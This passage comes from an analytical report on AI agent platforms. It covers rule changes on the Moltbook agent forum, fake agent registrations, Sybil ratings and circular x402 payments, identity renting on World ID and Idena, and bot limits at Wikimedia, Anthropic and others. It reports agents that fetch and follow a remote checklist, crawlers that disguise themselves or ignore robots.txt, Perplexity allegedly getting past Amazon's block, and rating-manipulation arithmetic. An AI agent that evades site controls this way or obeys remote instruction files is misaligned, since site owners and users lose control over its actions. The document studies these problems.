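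The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its user's computer and does tasks on a schedule. Simon Willison showed on his weblog that a user signs up by telling the agent to read a file on Moltbook's site and follow its instructions, which include adding Moltbook to the agent's scheduled tasks. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Two other files describe the site's functions and its limits.

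When Moltbook edits the checklist, every agent that follows it gets the new version at its next visit, so researchers can compare the days before and after the edit. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues made this comparison at the University of Passau in *Form Without Function* (2026). They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, and found 41 old copies of the instruction files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages.

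### Six rule changes

| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **31 January** | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| **5 February** | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with at least one comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| **8 February** | New agents get three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
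| **14 February** | No crypto promotion in the largest community, called "general" | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| **25 February** | Agents solve a maths puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629; spam rate: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| **About 1 March** | A redesigned checklist that discourages needless posts | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

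Most of these figures compare the seven days before a change with the seven days after it, but only four days of data follow the last change. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. Their main example of soft guidance is voting. The files recommended upvoting good contributions, yet 97.3% of comments never got an upvote.

Every agent downloaded the same files, so there was no control group. The comparisons also overlap, because the week before the first-day cap includes the switch to 30-minute visits and the week after it includes the start of the crypto ban. The first change came just as the site went offline until 3 February, after security researchers found its database unprotected (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Moltbook could have run a much better test by sending each new file to a random half of its agents.

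### The first-day cap and the crypto ban

New agents' activity fell by 88%, but a cap of 20 comments doesn't explain the fall very well. First-day posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 per new agent to 3.57, so nearly all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. The cap could cause that drop only if a few newcomers had been writing huge numbers of comments and the rest almost none. This is possible, since Li found one account that wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on 5 February.

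The average of 3.57 posts is a bigger problem, because it could not exceed three if the limit of three had held for every agent the study counted as new. Some of these agents may have registered days before they first posted, so their restricted period had already ended.

A change in the kind of newcomer could also explain the missing comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports that on 9 February, the day after the cap, 73,750 agents posted for the first time and 96% of all posts were token operations. Most of these were minting posts, in which a short line of code claims a quantity of a digital token, such as 100 units of one called CLAW. Agents that came to mint had no reason to comment. Ayan's figure for that one day is higher than the Passau count of 68,629 new agents for the whole week, so the two data sets differ, but both show a large influx of newcomers.

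The crypto ban's effect looks much smaller when crypto posts are compared with other posts. Crypto's share of posts in the "general" community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Combined with the daily counts, these shares imply that other posts there fell 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, while crypto posts fell 83%. If crypto posts had fallen only as fast as the others, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. By this estimate, the ban accounts for fewer than 1,000 of the 19,900 daily crypto posts that disappeared.

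Crypto's share had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, which may mean the ban was working slowly, but it jumped to 53.1% the following week. The ban also covered only one community, and minting agents had others to post in. Two communities named after the minting protocol held about 412,000 posts by the end of March.

### Puzzles and a new checklist

After the puzzles were introduced, posts rose by 160% and the spam rate nearly doubled, but these figures include posts that stayed hidden because their puzzles were unsolved. The share of posts that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. Multiplying these shares by the daily totals gives about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it, an increase of only 19%. If most of the spam was among the unverified posts, readers may have seen less of it than before, but the study gives no separate spam rate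 for verified posts.

It is also unclear what began on 25 February. Posts from the week before carried labels such as "verified" and "failed", so some kind of check probably existed earlier. The same update also loosened the rules on following, which Zerhoudi and colleagues think helped marginal content spread.

The March checklist included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in posts directly to this sentence. Some or all of the fall could instead be the fading of a surge that followed 25 February. The "before" period falls within that surge, and the rate after the fall, 17,616 posts a day, is still 45% higher than the rate before the surge. The date of the checklist change is also approximate, because the archive first captured the new version on 5 March.

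### Hard limits and soft guidance

Even at face value, the six results do not divide neatly into hard rules that worked and soft ones that failed, because the comment limit of 31 January was as hard as any of them on paper and did not hold. Li found that, five days later, four accounts posted 118,199 comments in a single day, although the limit of 100 each allowed them only 400 in total. Either the server did not enforce the limit or the accounts could easily get around it.

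The four accounts then almost stopped commenting, and their share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes the drop to an intervention by the platform, but the study does not describe one. The accounts' operator may instead have given up.

The crypto "filter" and the March checklist were also soft rules. The study quotes the filter as a sentence in an instruction file and describes no software that blocked crypto posts. Agents were likewise only asked not to post needlessly, yet the largest fall in posting that the study recorded came after that request.

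Zerhoudi and colleagues offer another distinction that fits better. They argue that an instruction matters more if it is a step in the checklist that agents work through at every visit than if it is in a reference file. The evidence for this is mixed. The March checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed and to make replying to activity on their own posts the top priority. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short for these habits to change.

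A limit is hard when the server refuses the extra request. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, reports that the site did enforce some limits. When the agents reached a limit, their scheduled sessions kept starting but produced nothing visible. The limit protected readers, but the agents kept wasting computing power. A checklist that told agents when to come back could have prevented that waste, so an enforced limit and a written instruction are probably more useful together.

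### Who ran the agents

A per-agent limit restrains a person only if that person has few agents. In the Passau study, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agent profiles, and 99.99% of those accounts had exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms.

The security company Wiz, which discovered the unprotected database, reported that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, among 13.7% of 27,269 agents. One operation had posted the same minting code 2,411 times under 136 names. When Li's four accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

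The counts disagree partly because they cover different agents. Registering took one automated request, so a simple script could create thousands of agents that never did anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that 184,909 agents had posted or commented by October, about 12% of those registered. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, counted 15,083 active accounts in the first 12 days and note that their method cannot detect an account that registers and stays silent. Wiz's count included all of these idle accounts. The Passau figure covers only agents with a linked X account, many of which arrived after Wiz's count.

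One person can also have several X accounts. Moltbook verifies an agent when somebody claims it through X, as *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes. If the site accepts only one agent per X account, the one-to-one ratio follows from that rule and doesn't show how many people are involved. Of the linked accounts, 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. Such accounts could belong to casual users who joined X just to claim an agent, or to a few people with hundreds of spare accounts each. Under such a rule, someone running a Sybil attack needs only a new X account for each extra agent.

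It is hard to tell even how often people were steering the agents by hand. Li treats irregular posting times as a sign of human prompting, and so classes 54.8% of agents with at least five posts as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous. But the Passau study found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents it examined, many of which acted in bursts far too fast for a person, so irregular timing alone is weak evidence of human prompting. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which is better evidence that people were involved.

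Users also write their own instruction files, which set an agent's personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). These instructions could conflict with Moltbook's checklist. An agent whose user told it to mint tokens all day had little reason to follow the checklist's advice about good conversation.

### Why agents posted so much

Minting and related token operations made up 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts that Ayan collected up to the end of March. About 64% of the agents that posted did nothing else. Outside developers had set up the scheme, and a program outside Moltbook read the posts and credited the tokens. An agent with a linked digital wallet could then claim its tokens on a blockchain.

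This meant each post could earn something even if nobody read it. Only 8.2% of the token posts received a comment, which made no difference to the senders. Filling the forum harmed everyone else, an externality much like that of constant checking on a booking site.

The first-day cap did not remove that payoff, and anyone who wanted to mint more could register more agents. The rush of first-time posters the day after the cap is consistent with people doing this, although minting may have just become popular that day. A charge per post slightly above the value of the tokens would have removed the incentive, whereas Moltbook's rules only made posting less convenient.

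Minting declined anyway, and by March agents were writing roughly as many ordinary posts as token posts each day. Ayan mentions falling rewards as a possible reason some agents moved from minting to conversation, but the data cannot confirm it.

The whole site has shrunk since. De Marzo and colleagues followed it until 6 October 2026, when it had accumulated 4.19 million posts. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and have fallen by more than 90%. Only a few dozen new agents now start posting or commenting each day, and the site gets roughly 10,000 posts a day. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

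De Marzo and colleagues set aside 0.8% of posts as targets of flooding by spam bots. Those posts held about half of all the comments the researchers had stored.

The decline is another reason to doubt the early results, because almost any restriction will seem to reduce activity in a population that loses most of its members within weeks. No before-and-after study seems to cover rule changes since March. A new limit would be much easier to assess now that posting no longer doubles or halves within a week.

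## What public records show about agent identities, reputations and payments

Researchers disagreed about how many people ran Moltbook's agents partly because they could study only what the site displayed. Some other agent systems keep their records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers store and update together. Anyone can download every entry since the system began, and no company can quietly delete one, so researchers can count every agent, rating and payment instead of working from a sample.

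Even a complete record shows that one account paid another, but not who owns the accounts or whether the buyer received anything. Results from public blockchains also may not apply to closed systems such as card networks or app stores, which can check who joins and remove fakes. Anyone can join a public blockchain, and crypto projects often reward activity with tokens or a place in a ranking, which gives people a reason to fake it. But only the owner of a closed system can count its fakes, so outsiders have to trust the owner's figures.

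### A registry of mostly empty entries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, so that an agent can look up an unfamiliar one before dealing with it. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services, and a reputation registry stores ratings. A third registry is for independent checks of agents' work, but it was almost empty, according to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026).

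*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Reviewers flagged as Sybils** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
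| **Share of ratings from flagged reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Rated agents with no other ratings** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of submitting a rating** | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. This count includes agents whether or not their services worked, so the number of working agents could be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file.

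Registering agents in bulk is easy. On Ethereum, 2.6% of registration transactions created nearly half of the agents, and the largest transaction created 182. A limit on each agent does little to constrain someone who can register that many.

Bulk registration can also be legitimate. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, presumably those of its customers. A limit on identities per registering account would have treated all those customers as one.

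### Ratings for a few cents or less

The reputation registry accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's own owner and operators. An owner can get around this by opening a new account and sending it enough money for the network fee.

The registry's built-in summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* changes the average to *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

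A fixed scale from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit many perfect scores. If an agent has *n* ratings, raising its average from *m* to *τ* takes *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect scores. For example, an agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents in total on Base. The median agent needed only one perfect score.

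The standard's designers did not expect anyone to rely on the raw average, which their specification warns is open to Sybil attacks. They leave users to choose which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues say the system for judging reviewers does not exist yet. Selecting one type of rating does not help much either, because reviewers use incompatible scales even within one type. Some scores labelled "review" seem to run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

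Few ratings include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had no proof of a payment or a task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

Xiong and colleagues flagged Sybils, or multiple accounts run by the same person, by tracing the first account that sent money to each reviewer. They grouped reviewers whose money traces back to the same source, even across different blockchains. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts has to put money for fees into each one, and it is easiest to send it all from one source.

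This method can flag innocent reviewers, because two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange can have the same first funder. The rule excludes money from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but exchanges can also pay from ordinary accounts. The method can also miss cheats who fund each account from a different source.

The largest groups do look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. But flagged reviewers did not always promote the agents they rated. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings typically raised the average by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

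Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard:

- **A test for live agents.** Every directory would apply the same check to an agent's file and hide empty entries.
- **Defined scales.** Each type of rating would have a fixed unit and range.
- **Sturdier averages.** The registry would use a median or something similar, and limit how much one reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
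- **Proof of dealings.** Each rating would have to refer to a completed payment or task.
- **Costs that rise with influence.** Reviewers would risk losing a deposit, or their ratings would count in proportion to what they had paid.
- **A standard Sybil filter.** The registry would group reviewers by funder or verified identity and cap the influence of each group.

The first two are simple and worth adopting. A median protects a score only when most ratings are honest, which is probably not the case on Base. The filter has the same weakness as the method for flagging Sybils, so customers of one exchange could have to share a single vote. Proof of payment looks stronger, but works only if payments are hard to fake.

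### Payments that go in circles

Between September 2025 and June 2026, x402 handled 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. This count comes from Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, whose lead author also led the free-riding tests on x402. Others have treated such totals as proof that agents already trade with each other on a large scale. Ling and colleagues tested whether the money ever left the payer's control:

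1. They traced who had funded each paying account, and joined accounts with the same dedicated funder into a cluster. Having the same exchange as a funder was not enough.
2. They traced where the recipients sent the money next.
3. They sorted each payment by whether the recipient was inside the payer's cluster, and whether any money left that cluster.

| Type of payment | Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
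|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious** | Back to the same account, or around a cluster that no money left | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| **Internal** | To an account in the same cluster, from which some money did leave | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| **Unattributed** | To an account outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three accounts that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belonged to an operator called lnpay. A funder gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each. Those accounts made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main account, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder.

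Internal payments may still be made for real customers, since a company that holds its customers' money may fund all their agents from one account. Ling and colleagues compare these payments to entries in a payment processor's own books, which nobody would count as sales by independent merchants.

Real outside demand is therefore at most $20.3 million, the value of all internal and unattributed payments, or $12.8 million without the internal ones. The lower estimate is $187,861, the value of unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. This is not a strict minimum, because payers and sellers with no visible link could still belong to the same person. It also excludes payments to genuine services outside the catalogue. The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, and real demand could be almost anywhere between them.

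The catalogue makes supply look larger than it is. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipient addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two addresses, which had earned about $2,234 between them, accounted for 77% of the listings, so an agent choosing a listing at random would usually pick one of those two sellers.

### Why bot-like timing no longer exposes fakes

Investigators of fake trading used to look for accounts that behaved like machines, with identical amounts, regular intervals and activity at all hours. Genuine AI agents also behave this way. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent for each search makes thousands of identical payments, possibly at night, from a wallet funded by the same provider as other users' wallets.

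Few of the accounts behind fictitious and internal payments were throwaways. Only about 2% were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

Time of day still helps a little in telling customers from fictitious payers, because many agents work when their users are awake. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning no change. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for accounts in internal clusters and 0.08 for those behind fictitious payments. A randomly chosen customer would have a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time. This measure is far too unreliable for blocking individual accounts, and it will probably become less reliable as more people leave agents working overnight.

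Three statistical models also classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. But the models learned from human-labelled examples, and Ling and colleagues warn that the labellers may have applied the same outdated stereotypes about bots.

Tracing the money avoids this problem because it works whether or not the payer is a machine. But an operator could hide circular payments by cashing out through an exchange and refilling its accounts from there. Those payments would then count as unattributed, so the 15% may include some fake payments.

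### What made the fakes so cheap

A fake payment cost almost nothing to send, because the money returned to the sender and the facilitator, which submits the payment to the blockchain, paid the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at about $356,000 in total, or a quarter of a cent per payment, though a second method gave a total of $143,000. Public rankings order services by number of payments, so operators had a reason to inflate their counts.

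Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Daily payments dropped by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the record. The charge may have deterred pointless traffic, as economic theory predicts, but several large groups of accounts were also shutting down within days of the change, and Ling and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

These findings weaken the case for accepting only ratings backed by payments. A seller could pay its own agent from a second account, rate the agent and get the money back. Weighting ratings by the amount paid could make things worse, since more than half of the value of x402 payments was fictitious. A registry could instead keep part of every payment that supports a rating. With a 5% levy, faking $100 of sales would cost $5, but honest buyers would pay the levy too.

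### A separate count of the same systems

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both systems again on 3 August. They found 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchains and 527,270 ratings. They also counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, an average of 5.5 cents each.

The later study describes x402 as an active market of frequent, small payments, which sounds much more favourable than the earlier study. But it did not test whether buyers and sellers were independent, so its count does not contradict the earlier findings. It counts every address that received money as a seller, which gives 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers. This seller count is over a hundred times the number of recipient addresses in Coinbase's catalogue in June.

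Even the daily total may depend on very few accounts. Ling and colleagues found that a single pair of accounts, one payer and one recipient, became active on 9 June and added about 395,000 payments a day. The later study found an average of 388,000 payments a day in total, and that pair could account for most of them if it was still active in July.

Some of the registry counts are hard to reconcile. Blockchain entries are permanent, yet three totals were lower in August than in May.

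| | Xiong and colleagues, May | Jin and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents on Base** | 50,985 | 40,591 |
| **Agents on Ethereum** | 32,343 | 29,172 |
| **Ratings on BNB Smart Chain** | 29,444 | 11,705 |

The results probably differ because Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains directly, whereas Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface, which may leave out some entries. In both studies, the number of registrations was a poor indicator of actual use. In August, BNB Smart Chain had 62% of all identities but only 2% of the ratings.

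### World ID's reach and legal trouble

A registry could count people instead of accounts if enough people had personhood credentials. More than 39 million people had joined World's network by July 2026, but only about 18 million had passed its iris scan, according to Eightco (2026), which took part in the network's latest funding round. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reports a similar gap in spring 2025, with 26.1 million World IDs and 12.35 million verified people. A limit per person could rely only on the scanned members, because World has no proof that the others are unique.

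World ID also has few users in places where many agents operate. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.1 million users in North America. A New York booking site that required World ID would turn away nearly all its customers. To make the credential more useful, World launched tools for banks in October that include checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

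Regulators have slowed the spread of World ID. By June 2025, Spain and Hong Kong had banned it, and Germany and Argentina were investigating it, according to Fortune (2025). Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* also reports bans or enforcement action in Brazil, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea.

Kenya's data regulator found that the company behind World had not assessed the privacy risks before scanning people's eyes. It also ruled that the company broke the requirement that people hand over their data voluntarily, because it gave them cryptocurrency for registering. The company has since deleted the Kenyan data, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

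The payments could also undermine limits per person, because someone who joined for the money and has no other use for the credential may be willing to rent it out. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often this happens with World ID, but an older system provides good evidence.

### How operators took over Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, aimed to give every verified person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve picture puzzles at the same moment, so one person could pass the test for at most two or three accounts. Idena also discouraged members from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings, which the seller could claim after the sale by destroying the account.

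According to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), these defences kept out bots and made accounts hard to sell, but operators got around them by paying people to solve the puzzles. The operators controlled the keys to these people's accounts and collected the rewards. A Russian operator said he had found more than 500 people willing to do this, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of nearly half the rewards.

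Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this control from accounts that acted at the same time and sent their money to the same place. Some members may have willingly handed over their keys to save themselves trouble. Whether they did so willingly matters for judging exploitation, but a limit per person fails either way. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Idena put notices on its puzzles to warn people whose accounts somebody else controlled, but the groups run by these operators kept growing.

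Idena then let members openly assign their accounts to a group. This made the groups visible but also cheaper to run, and within a year the large groups' share of accounts grew from 22% to 61%. However, each group got only one vote, so the large groups had 2.4% of the votes. A website could similarly give each visible group one allowance to share, but operators would then have a reason to hide their groups again.

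### What renting does to a limit per person

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging proof-of-personhood systems by what it costs one person to get each additional identity. Rewards on Idena, one such system, ranged from $1.60 to $98 a round, with a median of $14. An operator paying typical local wages for 15 minutes' work would have spent about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia.

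Even these low prices would deter a spammer who earns a cent from each account. They would not protect the restaurant-table lottery described earlier, where a second entry was worth up to $2.50 to a diner and $50 to a reseller. An identity rented for two weeks could enter 14 daily draws, so even at $14 it would cost $1 a draw.

Renting an identity therefore has to cost more than the holder can gain from it before the next check. A site could check more often or make each allowance smaller, but both would also inconvenience honest users. World IDs may cost more to rent than Idena accounts because members have to visit a scanner. Until somebody measures the rental price, a site should not assume that each credential represents one independent customer.

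### What a registry needs before others can rely on it

A site that collects its own charge needs very little from a registry. Fake x402 payments were cheap because the money returned to the payer, but a booking site that charges $1 per request keeps the dollar whoever sent it. A free allowance, a per-agent rate limit or a discount for a good reputation needs much more, because a user with extra identities gets extra benefits. Before a site offers any of these on the strength of a registry, the registry should meet five conditions:

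- **Its entries describe working agents.** *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link an agent's operator, service address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A name or wallet address alone is not enough.
- **An extra identity costs more than it is worth.** The cost can come from a fee, a deposit or a check on the person, but it has to match the most valuable thing the identity unlocks.
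- **Limits apply to the operator.** Sixty agents under one operator should share an allowance. A platform that registers agents for thousands of customers needs a way to show that they are separate.
- **A good record is expensive to fake.** Each rating should depend on a payment that the seller cannot simply return to itself, and no single reviewer should be able to decide the score.
- **A good record is hard to buy.** An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings belong to the identity. A buyer could therefore acquire years of good ratings along with it, unless the registry marks the change of owner or starts the record again.

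ERC-8004 does not yet meet these conditions. A booking site could still use it to look up an agent's address and services, but base its limits on something harder to multiply, such as a refundable deposit.

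## Limits and charges imposed by websites, AI providers and public bodies

Organisations that receive floods of automated requests have blocked bots, rationed their services and changed their prices, often in a hurry, without waiting for a reliable registry. Few seem to have published figures from both before and after these changes, so most of these cases are better evidence of why an organisation adopted a rule than of how well the rule worked.

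| | Load | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikimedia** (host of Wikipedia) | Bandwidth for media files up 50% | Rate limits, and paid plans for heavy users | Some crawlers evaded the limits; load afterwards unknown |
| **Small websites** | Crawlers slowed their servers | Anubis, a computational puzzle | One archive's visitors fell from 3,000 to 20 |
| **Anthropic** (AI provider) | Weekday peaks | Allowances that ran out faster at peak hours | About 7% of users expected to hit new limits; load afterwards unknown |
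| **GitHub** (coding assistant) | Long sessions with agents working in parallel | Paused sign-ups and tighter limits, then metered billing | Load afterwards unknown |
| **NIH** (US medical research funder) | Over 40 applications from one researcher in a round | Six applications per researcher a year | Effect hard to separate from other changes |
| **curl** (open-source software) | About 5% of security reports genuine | No more cash rewards | Reports improved, but so did AI models |
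| **Amazon** | Shopping agents that did not identify themselves | Blocks and a lawsuit | Perplexity allegedly got past the first block within a day |

### Crawlers at Wikimedia

AI companies collect training material with crawlers, which are programs that download web pages in bulk. Crawlers strained websites before personal agents became common. They caused the growth in Wikimedia's media bandwidth that began in January 2024, according to IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure*.

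EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia’s resources and infrastructure capacity* reports that bots made up 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of its page views. A bot's page view therefore generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which must come from its main data centres.

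Crawlers also use up capacity that Wikimedia keeps for emergencies such as surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, visitors playing a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan doubled Wikimedia's normal traffic.

A website can list the pages it doesn't want bots to visit in a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces them to comply. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that some crawlers ignored this file, disguised their identities and got around rate limits. Large companies did not always know how much they were downloading, because several teams could be downloading the same data. Even a small bill might make such a company notice how much it was taking.

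Wikimedia now charges some AI companies. Its paid plans include daily copies of its data, live updates and much higher request limits, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. The data itself remains free to reuse, so customers are paying for delivery. They will keep paying only while the paid feed is better than crawling, so the plans work best alongside limits that crawlers cannot easily evade. The terms are private, and it is not known whether the customers now crawl less.

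*Mining the commons* objects that these deals look close to enclosure, the fencing off of shared land for private gain. The comparison seems premature while readers and small users keep free access. It would be much stronger if Wikimedia began cutting the free plan to sell more subscriptions. But without the charge, Wikimedia's donors would cover the cost of serving the crawlers.

### Puzzles and paid crawling

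A small library can't sell a data feed to Microsoft. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a report on libraries and museums, found that changing robots.txt had limited effect. Institutions could also block internet addresses or whole regions, but blocking a region shuts out all its readers. They could move their collections behind logins, but that would end anonymous reading.

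The programmer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis, a gentler option, after AI crawlers overloaded Iaso's server. People had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times when 404 Media published *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its users include UNESCO and the open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg.

Anubis sits between visitors and a website. Before it lets a browser in, it makes the browser try numbers until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. When the result is written in base 16, getting four zeros takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and each additional zero multiplies that by 16. Anubis can check the answer with one calculation. The idea comes from Hashcash, an older scheme for making bulk e-mail require a lot of computation.

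The puzzle costs a crawler very little. If each puzzle takes one second and a processor rents for 3 cents an hour, solving a million puzzles would cost about $8. Reading a million pages would take fewer puzzles than that, because a visitor who has solved one can keep browsing for a while. The puzzle probably works mainly as a test of what software the visitor is running. Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common AI scrapers cannot run JavaScript, the programming language that web pages use, and so cannot attempt the puzzle.

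According to an anonymous post, visitors to a small college archive fell from 3,000 to 20 within half a day. This is one of the few before-and-after figures for any of these rules, and the drop was so fast and so large that Anubis almost certainly caused it. Some of the missing visitors could have been people who gave up or whose browsers failed the test, rather than bots, although 20 was about what the archive expected in summer.

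The protection may not last. In August 2025, Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts open-source code, posted that crawlers seemed to have learned to solve the puzzles (*AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*). A site could respond with harder puzzles, but these would burden people with old phones more than companies with data centres. A commenter on *Anubis works* had to solve a new puzzle for every page while travelling by train, because the train's internet address kept changing. *Anubis*, the software's documentation, warns that some search engines may stop listing a site that uses it.

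Unlike a toll, the puzzle also raises no money that a site could return to its users, even though it uses everyone's electricity and time.

**Paid crawling** would turn the charge into income for the website. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing Pay per crawl, which lets a website set a price per page. As with x402, a crawler gets a 402 reply with the price and can repeat its request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare then collects the money for the website. It recognises crawlers by signatures such as those of Web Bot Auth, so a crawler that disguises itself as a person's browser is not charged. Cloudflare does not appear to have published how much the system earns websites or how far it reduces their traffic.

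Cloudflare's default settings may have a larger effect than its prices. Since 15 September 2026, websites that join Cloudflare have by default admitted search crawlers but blocked AI training bots and users' agents on pages with advertisements, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. A user's assistant may therefore fail on a site whose owner never considered whether to allow agents.

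### Peak hours and metered prices at AI providers

AI companies also face heavy use by some of their own customers. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that some subscribers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock. One had used computing worth tens of thousands of dollars on a $200-a-month plan. Anthropic introduced weekly limits that August and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

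A weekly limit applies equally at all hours, so in March 2026 Anthropic tried two measures that depended on the time of day. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled customers' five-hour allowances outside the busiest hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). On 26 March, it announced that these allowances would run out faster on weekdays between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time, but left weekly limits unchanged. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes the announcement.

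This was close to a congestion charge, except that it used up customers' allowances faster instead of charging them money. If an allowance covers 60 tasks and each task counts double at peak times, someone who needs 20 tasks done during the morning peak notices no difference. Someone who needs 50 has to stop after 30, but can do the other 20 later in the day without losing anything from the weekly limit. The rule therefore encouraged heavy users to move work to off-peak hours without reducing how much they could do in a week.

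It also left most users with no reason to change, whereas an ideal congestion charge would apply to every task sent in the morning. But sparing light users makes a rule much easier to accept, and agents' background work is probably the easiest to move. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, advised customers to move their largest background jobs out of the morning.

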